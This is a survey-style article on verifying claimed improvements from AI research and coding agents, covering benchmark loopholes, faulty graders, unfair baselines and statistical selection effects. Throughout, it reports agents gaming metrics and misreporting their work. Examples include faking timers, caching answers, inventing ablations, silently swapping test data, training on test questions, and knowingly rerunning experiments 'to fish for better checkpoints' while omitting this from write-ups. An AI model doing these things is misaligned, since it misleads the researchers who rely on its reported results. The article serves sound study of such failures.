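These shortcuts differ a lot in seriousness. Replacing the timer is unjustified, but lower precision is a standard way to make kernels faster, and Lin and colleagues allow it where the result stays within tight limits. Without the lower-precision category, the rate is about 8%.

The 32.8% for CUDA-L1 is not directly comparable with the 14.5%, because the CUDA-L1 figure covers only the programs that came out of training, not every attempt. Selecting programs for speed makes shortcuts more common among those kept. If each attempt independently had a 14.5% chance of containing a shortcut, ten attempts would have a 79% chance of including at least one with a shortcut, and such an attempt would often be the fastest. An agent's best result therefore needs more checking than its typical result.

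### Checks on a suspicious gain

The cheapest check needs no rerun. A GPU can perform only so many calculations per second and move only so much data, so every task has a minimum running time:

minimum time = the larger of (calculations ÷ peak calculations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second)

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, shows how to calculate the minimum time a kernel needs. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion calculations. An NVIDIA H100 can do about 990 trillion per second at the precision in question, so the calculations need at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, so the calculations set the limit. Any kernel that finishes in less than 0.138 milliseconds is not doing all the calculations at that precision. If PyTorch took 0.2 milliseconds, a kernel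 that did all the calculations could be at most about 1.45 times faster, and a reader could dismiss a claimed 150-fold speedup without running anything.

Lin and colleagues use such a limit to decide which submissions to audit. Beating it isn't proof of cheating, because the limit may be wrong. Their tool uses the sizes of the arrays, not their values, so it can miss legitimate savings. In the diagonal matrix task, a limit based on full multiplication would make the valid row-scaling kernel look impossibly fast. The check also misses false gains that stay within the limit. For accuracy scores, the nearest equivalent is a limit set by label quality. If 3% of the leaf labels were wrong, a validation accuracy of 99% would suggest that the model had seen those labels.

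If the gain is physically possible, the next step is to change the order of the runs. A kernel that relies on an answer left in memory will fail if it runs in a fresh process before PyTorch has computed that answer. The harness can also fill the output block with junk values first, so that any part the kernel doesn't write is obviously wrong. Run order also affects legitimate kernels, because whichever program runs second often benefits from a GPU that has already warmed up. Li and colleagues therefore run the two programs in random order in every round. When a speedup exceeds 3, or is more than twice the previous best, they repeat the measurement on a second GPU of the same type and accept the speedup only if the two results differ by less than 10%.

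Testing on new inputs exposes code that reuses saved answers. Some CUDA-L1 programs stored each result under the memory address of its input and returned it whenever that address came up again, even if the input there had changed. A few of these wrong answers passed the correctness check because they were close enough to the right ones. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues copy the inputs to a new address before every timed run and repeat the correctness check with different random values. Li and colleagues tested kernels on 1,000 random inputs because they considered the five used in earlier work too few. KernelBench v0.1 offers inputs with unusual distributions, because a kernel can handle typical numbers correctly and fail on extreme ones.

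Testing on new inputs can't catch the kernel that always writes 1 in the softmax task, because 1 is always the correct answer. The person checking has to look at the task itself and confirm that the correct answer changes with the input. The Stanford lab repaired several KernelBench tasks that failed this test.

Next, the timer has to cover all the work. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at the same time. KernelBench timed only the main stream, so a program that sent its work to another one seemed to finish almost at once. Of the CUDA-L1 programs, 82 exploited this flaw, which can be fixed by waiting for every stream to finish before stopping the timer. METR removed 17 solutions that used streams because it could not time them properly, and SOL-ExecBench bans streams altogether. Streams also have legitimate uses, so both will have rejected some code that wasn't cheating.

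Some programs also delayed work until after the clock stopped, by returning a placeholder and computing the answer only when the correctness check accessed it. Li and colleagues now require the answer to exist in memory before the timing ends. In a speed test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, work was moved to before the clock started. The harness also has to verify that the timing functions are still the original ones, which Lin and colleagues do before and after each run.

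Even accurate timings are uninformative when the task is too short. Starting a kernel takes a small fixed amount of time, and on dozens of the original KernelBench tasks this could take longer than the computation itself. The Stanford lab enlarged those tasks, which increased the running time of one simple operation from 0.013 milliseconds to about 7 milliseconds.

### Scoring on tasks the agent never saw

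The checks so far look for known faults, and agents keep finding new ones. A more general test is to score the finished system on held-out tasks. If the gain disappears there, something was wrong with the original gain, even if nobody can identify the fault.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study from an ICLR 2026 workshop, applied this test to thousands of agent runs with three leading models. The agents could see their scores on a public set of tasks while they improved their code, and the researchers then scored the code on a hidden set that represented real use. On KernelBench, 73.8% of the optimizations raised the public score without raising the hidden one. On ALE-Bench, an algorithm-design benchmark, the figure was 46.8%. The study's abstract appears in an appendix to *SpecBench* (2026), a later version of the same work.

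The study counts all of these as reward hacking, but that doesn't mean the agent cheated on three quarters of the kernels. A kernel may be correct and really faster for the one input size the agent could test, but no faster for others. Lange and colleagues saw this in robust-kbench, where their kernels for two simple operations lost speed on input sizes they had not been optimized for, but a kernel for a larger block of an image network kept its advantage. The held-out score can't show whether a gain disappeared because of a trick or because of overfitting. That distinction matters a great deal for judging the agent's honesty, but makes little difference to someone deciding whether to use the code.

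The amount of gaming also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a language model tools and decides what it does next. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 48 tasks based on research papers. In each task, the agent had to improve on a paper's published result, starting from the imperfect code its researchers had released. Gaming rates reached 47.9% with a standard scaffold called Modular. Moukpe and colleagues observed no gaming with ARG, a scaffold that searches over many candidate solutions. ARG also raised GPT-5's success rate from 9.4% to 33.9% with the same time allowance.

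This result is surprising because one would expect a system that searches harder for high scores to find more loopholes. Judging by its name, ARG appears to come from the researchers' own organization, Algorithmic Research Group, so an independent replication would be valuable. The comparison also changes the whole scaffold at once, so it does not show which part of ARG prevented the gaming. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a gaming rate as a property of the model alone. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) also supports this conclusion. In that study, a system repeatedly rewrote a research agent's scaffold and selected versions by their grades. Later versions gamed kernel tasks less often, although kernel tasks played no part in the selection. The test was small, with 38 combinations of kernel and training context, and it did not identify which rewrites were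 responsible.

Agents sometimes disclose their own shortcuts. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes another self-improving research system, covers four incidents of gaming. In two, the agents had written about the exploit before the operator noticed it in the scores. One group of agents listed a loophole under "review risk" in their final message, and another agent recorded in its notebook that it intended to use one. Agents in the same project also reported a broken checking program when they could have exploited it. Four incidents are too few to show how often agents disclose exploits, but reading their notes takes little effort.

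### Graders that fail on their own

A harness can produce a false gain even if no agent exploits it. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recomputed results from two public leaderboards for AI agents, using only their published files. One of them, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), includes a test in which an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. Nine models were tested with two scaffolds, one built for this test and one for general use. On tasks that involve the reservation database, scores were 13 points lower with the general scaffold.

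The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, which usually required the simulated customer to send a stop signal. The general scaffold tended to send a closing message and exit without waiting for a reply, so HAL graded only 51% of that scaffold's conversations, compared with 98% of the specialized scaffold's, and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the ungraded conversations under the same rules, the general scaffold's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the gap between the two scaffolds closed.

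Part of that rise is less impressive than it looks, because in many of the tasks the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged, and an agent that did nothing would pass. On tasks that required a change, the pass rate rose only from 28% to 33%. Those extra passes were real, because the agent had made the required change in each one.

An automated research agent that replaced the general scaffold with the specialized one would have measured a 13-point improvement and probably credited it to the specialized design. Counting the graded conversations would have exposed the error, as counting the photographs would in the leaf example, but checking physical limits or using fresh inputs would not have. Liu recommends that leaderboards publish this count with every score.

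Liu found three other errors, none of which stopped the pipeline with an error message. HAL had counted some costs twice, exactly doubling the total in 70 of 134 runs, and its records of the agents' actions included actions by the grader. On the other leaderboard, τ²-bench, regrading old files with new software lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points because the software misidentified the type of test the files came from. An agent's before-and-after comparison can go wrong in the same way if the harness changes between the two runs, so both scores should come from the same version.

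Two leaderboards are not enough to estimate how common such errors are, but both were carefully maintained and Liu found the errors within days. HAL's maintainers confirmed the three errors on their leaderboard within five weeks and added warnings, but had not corrected the numbers by early November 2026.

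## Checking the baseline and the choice of benchmark

Even in a harness without bugs, a useless change can look good if the baseline was run at a disadvantage. A fair comparison requires running the baseline and the new method in the same harness, on the same data, with equal compute and tuning.

Rerunning the baseline matters because a score from an old log or a published paper may come from a different harness. Liu's regraded leaderboard files showed that a different harness alone can create a large gap. A copied score may also have been invented, like the 12-second baseline in the CIFAR-10 speed test. Equal compute includes equal training time. The leaf baseline was trained for less time than its challenger, the kind of difference that the benchmark InnovationEval adjusts for.

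Unequal tuning is easy to miss because an agent spends most of its experiments on its own idea. Suppose the agent adds an extra layer to the leaf classifier and tries it at four learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the model. The baseline has only run at 0.001. Every score below is an average over many seeds, to keep luck out of the example.

| Learning rate | Baseline | With the extra layer |
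|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 0.003 | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.01 | 83.5% | 83.4% |
| 0.03 | 82.0% | 82.2% |

The agent compares its best result, 83.4%, with the baseline's 81.1% and reports a gain of 2.3 points. With the same four tries, the baseline reaches 83.5%, so the gain came from tuning the learning rate and the extra layer added nothing useful. Melis and colleagues found the same problem in a series of published language model designs.

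Copying the new method's best settings to the baseline takes less compute than a second search. It would work here, because both versions do best at 0.01, but it fails when the two methods need different settings. It is fairer to give each method the same number of trials, over a range that suits it, and to pick the winner by the same rule. A reader with the logs can count the runs for each method, but the count can be misleading if people spent years tuning the baseline before the agent started, because then the new method has had less tuning.

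### An outside test of the first AI Scientist

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) published an early outside evaluation, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They tested the first AI Scientist, the 2024 predecessor of The AI Scientist-v2, running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024.

The system's task was to make an algorithm use less energy, and it needed a working program to start from. Baumgart, a third-year undergraduate, wrote one around FunkSVD, a simple algorithm for recommending films. FunkSVD learns a short list of numbers for each user and each film, and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. It trained on 80% of MovieLens-100k, a public set of 100,000 film ratings, with 10% kept for validation and 10% for testing. The metric was the root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures the typical gap between predicted and real ratings, so lower is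 better.

Beel and colleagues supplied two ideas and the system generated ten more. It labeled all twelve as novel, although several were well-known techniques. Five of the twelve experiments (42%) failed because the system couldn't fix its coding errors. It wrote papers about the other seven, and four of those papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

In one paper, the system claimed to have made the algorithm more energy-efficient. Its evidence was a better RMSE and a training time of 115 seconds instead of 116, but memory use rose. Beel and colleagues describe this as consuming more computational resources, which is true of the memory but not of the time. A one-second difference could easily be chance, and the system didn't test for that. RMSE measures accuracy, so a better RMSE doesn't show that the method saved energy. A method designed to save energy would probably lose some accuracy,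 if anything, and the system didn't explain why accuracy improved.

The clearest baseline failure involved cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a model will do on new data. K-fold cross-validation splits the data into k parts, or folds, trains the model k times, tests it on a different fold each time and averages the k scores. E-fold cross-validation, one of the two ideas that Beel and colleagues supplied, adjusts the number of folds to save energy while keeping the estimate reliable. The system was supposed to try e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but it left e at 2 throughout. It also didn't rerun the k-fold baseline, and e-fold appeared superior.

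That result is impossible, according to Beel and colleagues, because e-fold can at best match k-fold with less computation. The apparent advantage must therefore have come from a faulty comparison. The starting program used a single 80/10/10 split, so the score used as the baseline may not have come from k-fold cross-validation. A reader who knew the purpose of e-fold could have rejected the claim without reading the code.

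The system's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but caught none of the serious faults. It often complained that a paper used a single small dataset, which the researchers had chosen. It also rejected four of five human-written papers that human reviewers had accepted, so its rejections were little evidence of a paper's quality.

This evaluation covered one dataset, one starting program and a language model that is now more than two years old, so its 42% failure rate is no guide to today's agents. An agent using a much better model could still omit the baseline if the procedure doesn't require a rerun.

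Papoyan, in *AI Scientist in Practice*, repeated the evaluation with the same language model and dataset. Papoyan was a student at the University of Siegen and did the work for a course that Beel helped run, so the two evaluations are not fully independent. Three of eight experiments failed. The other five led to papers, and in each the system claimed to save time or energy, improve accuracy, or several of these. The system never repeated a run with a different seed and gave little or no reason for its choice of hyperparameters.

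In one of the five papers, the original program learned 50 numbers for each user and film. The system reported that calculated starting values for those numbers worked better than random ones, but it used a model that learned only 10. Unless the system also reran the random baseline with 10 numbers, its comparison changed the size of the model as well as the starting values.

### A published method as the baseline

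A published method should be harder to beat than a simple starting program. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, built a system that starts from a published paper and its code and looks for an improvement. They gave it three papers, two of which Miyai had co-written, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the coding.

Once the system has a working version of an idea, it modifies that version up to 50 times and stops when one scores higher than the published method. It does not modify the published method. Every successful search therefore ends with a gain over the baseline, but the system may have made 50 attempts to beat a single version of the published method.

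Even with this advantage, the gains were small. Miyai and colleagues submitted papers from an earlier version of the system to the Agents4Science conference, which rejected them. Its AI reviewers criticized the limited improvement over the baselines and the lack of comparisons with other methods. Miyai and colleagues accepted both criticisms and thought they mostly applied to the newer papers too. They added that some of the successful versions may have done better by chance and might not work on other datasets.

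In their view, adding more comparisons would have required human help, because someone has to choose suitable methods and reproduce them accurately. Asking the agent for the missing results can make matters worse. When an AI reviewer criticized a draft during the writing stage for having too few ablations, the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up.

Miyai and colleagues also saw false gains in which the new method exploited information it should not have used. One of the three published methods decides whether an image belongs to a set of known categories. The test program feeds it images in batches that contain either only known categories or only unfamiliar ones. The agent often wrote code that normalized values within a batch, so an image's score depended on other images of the same kind. This information would not be available in real use, where images are not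 sorted beforehand.

The comparison was invalid even though the baseline and the new method ran on the same images in the same harness. An expert would see at once that the batches make this kind of normalization illegitimate. Miyai and colleagues expect such mistakes to continue as coding agents improve, because recognizing them takes knowledge of the field.

### Which datasets an agent picks

An agent can treat its baseline fairly and still report misleading results by testing on unusually easy data. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested for this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, using an invented task that no model could have seen in training. Each example is a sequence of colored shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might combine conditions such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth shape is red".

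Luo and colleagues built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty by making the rules more complex, the sequences longer or the set of symbols larger, and grouped them into five levels. All the datasets had the same number of examples and the same balance of labels. The researchers gave them random five-letter names to hide their difficulty and changed the order of the list in every run. The agent had to choose four datasets to test its method on. In one condition, it also saw a best previous score for each dataset. The researchers had made up these scores so that harder datasets had lower ones.

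The AI Scientist-v2 generated 1,000 research ideas in each condition. It named its datasets in 350 of the ideas when it could see the previous scores, and in 308 when it couldn't. The choices in those ideas were distributed as follows:

| Difficulty | With previous scores | Without previous scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
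| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

Picking at random would put about 20% of the choices in each row. The system's choices were close to that without the scores, but with the scores it strongly favored easy datasets. The scores were its only clue to difficulty, so they must have caused the shift.

It's less clear that the system chose easy datasets to make its method look good. A new method can gain at most 2 points on a dataset where the best earlier method reached 98%, compared with 40 points where it reached 60%. Choosing easy datasets therefore raises the headline accuracy but limits the gain over the baseline. The system may simply have associated high scores with good datasets. Luo and colleagues didn't run any of these ideas, so the experiment shows which datasets the system planned to use, not how much its results would have been inflated.

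Luo and colleagues also tested Agent Laboratory, another open-source research system, which did not choose datasets by difficulty. It chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. Without the previous scores, it did so in 79.6% of 927 runs. They had shuffled the list, so this amounted to a random choice and did no harm, but with a list sorted from easiest to hardest it would select the easiest datasets.

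A person can prevent both problems by choosing the datasets before the agent starts. If the agent chooses them instead, a reader should look for the full list of candidates and ask why the agent left the others out.

### Undisclosed changes to the data

Fixing the datasets works only if the agent then uses them. Luo and colleagues found that agents sometimes didn't, in an experiment designed to test whether agents would cheat by training on the test data. They randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. No method can predict a random flip without access to the test labels, so even a perfect understanding of the hidden rule would give an accuracy of only about 80% or 70%. A score well above that would suggest that the agent had looked at the test labels.

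Each system did 20 runs. Luo and colleagues found no training on test data, but they found several scores above the limit. The AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% in three runs and 97.5% in a fourth. In these four runs, and in another that scored 80.3%, it had tested on part of the data or on data it had generated itself, although its instructions included a script for loading the full dataset. Its papers sometimes left out the change in test data.

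Luo and colleagues told the system that the best previous score was 80% or 70%, depending on the share of flipped labels. A paper that sets 100% beside 80% appears to report a 20-point improvement, but the two scores come from different data. Rerunning or tuning the baseline would not fix the comparison unless the baseline also ran on the substituted data.

Agent Laboratory had two such runs, and neither paper disclosed the change. In one, it used a subset of the data and scored 71%, just over the 70% limit. In the other, it made its own synthetic dataset, explaining in its logs that this would allow faster training or prototyping. That run scored only 66%, so a reader looking for impossible scores would have missed it. A reader could catch most subsets by comparing the number of test examples in the results with the number in the original dataset, but would have to read the data-loading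 code to find synthetic data of the same size.

The reason Agent Laboratory gave is ordinary, since researchers often use a small sample while getting a program to work. The report becomes misleading when the agent does not switch back to the full data and presents the trial result as the final one. Both systems used language models that are now old, and 20 runs of each are too few to estimate a reliable rate.

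### How much a better prompt can do

A baseline sometimes scores low because the model was not prompted properly. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small language model that had been through only the first stage of training. Such a base model has learned to continue text, but not to follow instructions or answer in a required format. Each run paired one of four base models with one of seven benchmarks. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to benchmarks where the model developers' own training produces smaller gains.

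The base models scored 7.5% on average, and the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, roughly tripled this to 23.2%. Rank and colleagues also tested the untrained models with a few worked examples in the prompt and without the chat format used in the main test, which raised their score to 18.1%. A better prompt was thus enough to achieve about two thirds of the apparent gain from training, and the agent's lead over the prompted models was only 5.1 points.

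| Benchmark | Base models | Base models with examples | After training by Opus 4.6 | Developers' own versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
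| HealthBench (medical advice) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

BFCL, where a model has to write a function call in exactly the right form, contributes about 5.5 points under the benchmark's weights, which is more than the whole 5.1-point lead. On the other six benchmarks together, the trained models did slightly worse than untrained models with a better prompt.

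Readers can spot a warning sign in the GPQA row without rerunning anything. GPQA is a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%, so a baseline of 8.5% means that the models often failed to give a usable answer. Opus 4.6 tripled the models' score, but only to about the level of random guessing. Rank and colleagues expected that an agent could reach an overall score of around 30% just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

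The objection to the prompted baseline is that it breaks the rule about using the same harness. Rank and colleagues kept the prompt fixed in the main test so that any gain would come from training. The 7.5% baseline is right for the claim that training improved performance under that prompt, but 18.1% is much better for the claim that training gave the models abilities they couldn't otherwise show. Testing the trained models with the same examples in the prompt would be better still, since they might improve too.

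Comparing an agent's model with the developer's own version can also make the agent look better than it is. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on BFCL, while Google's own version scored 67%. But the agent only had to raise the score on that benchmark, whereas Google was building a general assistant. Some agents also broke the rules by training on the test questions. An AI judge checked for this, and any run it flagged received the base model's score. Opus 4.6 was flagged 12 times in 84 runs, more than any other agent.

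Newer agents do better, with the best scoring about 28% in a later version of *PostTrainBench*. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol raised one base model's score from 4.5% to 36.5%, while the developer's own version of that model scored 44.8%. The agent reached 75% on GSM8K and 56% on HumanEval. Untrained models given examples in the prompt averaged only 45.0% and 31.5% on those two benchmarks, so prompting alone probably can't explain the newer gains.

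## Telling a gain from noise and selection

Even with a sound harness and a fair baseline, a new version can score higher by luck. In the leaf example, the five baseline runs average 81.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If scores are normally distributed, about two thirds of runs fall within one standard deviation of the average.

Many systems vary less than this, so these calculations assume a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Suppose an agent makes a change that has no effect, and runs the old and new versions once each. If the runs are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71 points. The new version will score higher half the time, and at least 0.5 points higher 24% of the time. If the change really added 0.5 points, the new version would still score lower 24% of the time. One run of each version therefore can't show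 whether a half-point gain is real, although chance would almost never produce a 3-point gain.

### The best of many runs

Agents seldom stop after one attempt. If an agent tries 20 useless changes and reports the best score, that score is too high because of a selection effect, the inflation that comes from reporting the best of many noisy results. Its size can be worked out as follows, assuming that the runs are independent and that their scores follow the same normal distribution:

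1. Measure each score in standard deviations above or below the true average, and write Φ(x) for the chance that one run scores below x.
2. The best of n runs is below x only if all n of them are, which has probability Φ(x)^n.
3. The average value of the best run is therefore n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx, where φ is the normal curve.
4. For n = 20, a computer puts this integral at 1.87. Multiplying by 0.5 points gives 0.93 points.

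So the best of the 20 beats a typical baseline run by about 0.93 points, even though all the versions are equally good. The lead grows slowly with the number of runs, from 0.58 points for the best of 5 to 1.25 for the best of 100 and 1.62 for the best of 1,000.

With the leaf classifier's larger spread of 1.0 point, the best of 20 useless changes would score 81.1 + 1.87, or about 83.0%, the same score the agent credited to edge sharpening. A reader can't interpret a run's score of 83.0% without knowing how many other runs there were, so a report should declare all of them.

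### A loop that keeps lucky runs

Autoresearch and similar loops keep any change that beats the best score so far. Suppose such a loop runs the baseline once and then tries 100 changes, none of which has any effect. The scores from these 101 runs differ only by chance.

The loop accepts a change when its run is the best so far. Among the first k runs, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one holds the record is 1/k. The expected number of accepted changes is the sum of these chances over the 100 changes:

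1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

The final recorded score is the best of 101 runs, which is on average 2.51 standard deviations, or about 1.25 points, above the true score. The agent can report four improvements and a total gain of 1.25 points, with an explanation for each step, even though nothing has improved. A plot of the record scores would look plausible, because new records come quickly at first and then more slowly, much as real progress does when the easy ideas run out.

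The figure of 4.2 holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the runs are independent, share that distribution and never tie. The figure of 1.25 points also requires the distribution to be normal. In real loops, the runs don't share a distribution, because few changes have exactly zero effect. Many changes make the system worse, and these are less likely to set a record, so a loop that tries mostly bad ideas should accept fewer than 4.2 in 100. But it can still accept a slightly harmful change after a lucky run, which makes the system worse while the recorded score goes up.

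The same calculation can also count in an agent's favor. Karpathy's published plot shows 83 experiments and 15 kept changes. Noise alone would produce about 4 kept changes, give or take 2, so at least some of the 15 were probably real improvements. The calculation doesn't identify which ones, but the last was a change of random seed, which surely wasn't a real improvement.

A lucky record also blocks later improvements. If the recorded best is 1.25 points too high, a change that really adds 0.5 points must score 0.75 points above its own average to beat it, which happens about 7% of the time. Rerunning the current best before each comparison would remove this obstacle, but with one run of each, half of the changes that have no effect would pass.

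### How many seeds are enough

Averaging over several seeds reduces the noise. If each of the two versions gets n seeds, the standard error of the difference between their averages is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score.

A test at the 5% level reports an effect only if the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when the versions are equally good. A test with 80% power detects a real gain of the stated size 80% of the time. For that, the real gain has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Writing δ for the real gain and solving for n gives:

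n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/δ)²

When both σ and δ are 0.5 points, n is 15.7, so each arm needs about 16 seeds and the comparison takes 32 runs. Any average lead above 0.35 points then counts as a gain.

| Real gain to detect | Seeds per arm, standard deviation 0.5 | Seeds per arm, standard deviation 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 points | 16 | 63 |
| 0.25 points | 63 | 252 |
| 0.1 points | 393 | 1,570 |

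The formula treats the standard deviation as known, but researchers have to estimate it from the same runs, which raises the number of seeds needed from 16 to 17 and from 4 to 6 in the two cases. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds needed.

A night of autoresearch allows about 100 five-minute runs, enough to test five changes and a baseline with 16 seeds each. The agent normally uses those runs to try 100 changes once each. This is a reasonable way to find candidates if the agent then reruns the best few with new seeds and judges them only by the new scores, since the original scores were high partly because of luck.

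Running many tests brings the selection effect back. If an agent tests 100 useless changes at the 5% level, about five will show a statistically significant effect, and about half of those will look like gains. One correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the number of seeds needed per arm in the main example from 16 to 38. Picking one finalist and testing it once on new seeds usually takes less compute.

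Agents can also save runs by giving both versions the same seed. Prime Intellect found that several models did this in its speed benchmark because two runs with the same seed differed much less than runs with different seeds. If the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.75 on shared seeds, four shared seeds measure the difference about as precisely as 16 separate seeds for each version. This fails if the change alters how the program uses its random numbers, since the runs then have little in common. A gain on a single shared seed shows only that the change helps with that seed.

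In a community contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, a record counts only if it clears a statistical noise floor. Prime Intellect says this rule is meant to prevent "seed hacking".

### Agents that knew they were fishing

All of this can happen unintentionally, but some agents have knowingly used noise to raise their scores. The clearest case comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether agents can match a human discovery in machine learning. Owen and Bye presented the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026).

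The human discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to continue text. Epoch chose two agents that had never seen the SDPO paper, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked each to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. The agents had to come up with the idea, write the code, run the experiments and analyze the results themselves, and repeat the cycle until they succeeded or gave up.

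Neither came close to SDPO. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's produced a small gain, apparently because Sol copied older methods available to it. On a generous assessment, this was 35% of the gain from SDPO, but Sol's method also made training much slower. The share fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, so slower training may not account for the whole drop.

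Both agents claimed more than this. After struggling to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from whichever came out well, as in the best-of-20 example. Their transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and only for some of the metrics, while Sol didn't mention its reruns at all.

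Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. Confusion seems the least likely, given what the agents wrote while they worked. Whatever the explanation, anyone who read only the write-ups would have been misled about how much the methods achieved.

The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. Both agents described their mechanisms in detail but barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had built on it. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. They left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both, and an accurate description of a mechanism can easily make readers think the mechanism worked.

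Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Both showed signs of having memorized its details, so the test no longer measured whether they could discover the technique. Astra used a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO and got the highest score of any agent. It didn't mention SDPO in its account, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several disappointing experiments, and presented a different change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score.

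Neither matched the original paper's result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's full text. Agents that had the right idea still failed to get its full benefit, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

InnovationEval has so far used only one human discovery, so the 15% may be unusually low or high. The target may also be slightly too hard, because researchers tend to publish their better results. If luck contributed to SDPO's published gain, the agents achieved a somewhat larger share of the real gain. That would not affect the finding about the reruns, which comes from the agents' own transcripts.

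### Choosing by test score

An agent can also inflate its score without rerunning anything, by choosing which version to report after seeing the test results. Luo and colleagues tested whether the built-in selection steps of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 do this. They had each system carry out 20 research projects and took five candidate versions from each. The candidates had a clear order, from one that scored best on the training, validation and test data to one that scored worst on all three.

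The researchers then made a second copy of each set in which they reversed only the test scores, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score, and vice versa. A selection step that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates from both copies. Luo and colleagues gave each copy to the system's selection step ten times per project, for a total of 200 choices in each condition.

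| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems relied on the test scores, but to different degrees. The AI Scientist-v2 never chose the worst candidate from the original sets, but chose that same candidate almost half the time when it had the best test score. Agent Laboratory still chose the top candidate more often than any other. The difference may arise because Agent Laboratory scores each candidate separately, while The AI Scientist-v2 compares all five at once. The 200 choices are repeats from only 20 projects, so they provide less information than choices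 from 200 separate projects would, but the shifts are too large to attribute to chance.

A human researcher who just wants the best program might sensibly make the same choice, because a version that does well in validation and badly on the test data may have overfitted. But the chosen version's test score is then no longer a fair estimate of how it will do on new data, because the score was used to choose it.

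The experiment doesn't show how much this inflates scores in ordinary projects. Validation and test scores usually agree, so a selection step that uses both will often choose the same version it would have chosen from validation scores alone. If five versions were equally good and their test scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, choosing the highest would add 0.58 points on average. Hiding the test scores from the selection step would fix the problem, but switching to a better language model without hiding them would not.

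Choosing among metrics can have the same effect as choosing among runs. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues gave each system two equally suitable ways of weighting accuracy, corrupted some test labels so that one would come out lower, and checked which the system reported. They found no evidence of deliberate misuse. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which metric the instructions listed first. With one metric first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs. With the other first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs and left out the lower one in the other three. That looks selective, but three runs are too few to establish a pattern. The AI Scientist-v2 often replaced both metrics with its own. A reader can't always tell whether an agent chose a metric arbitrarily or because it gave a better result, so it's safer to fix the metric before the agent starts.

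### A held-out test, used once

A held-out test removes the selection effect if the agent commits to one version beforehand and that version is tested only once. In the loop with 100 useless changes, the validation score would end up 1.25 points too high, but the held-out test would show no gain on average.

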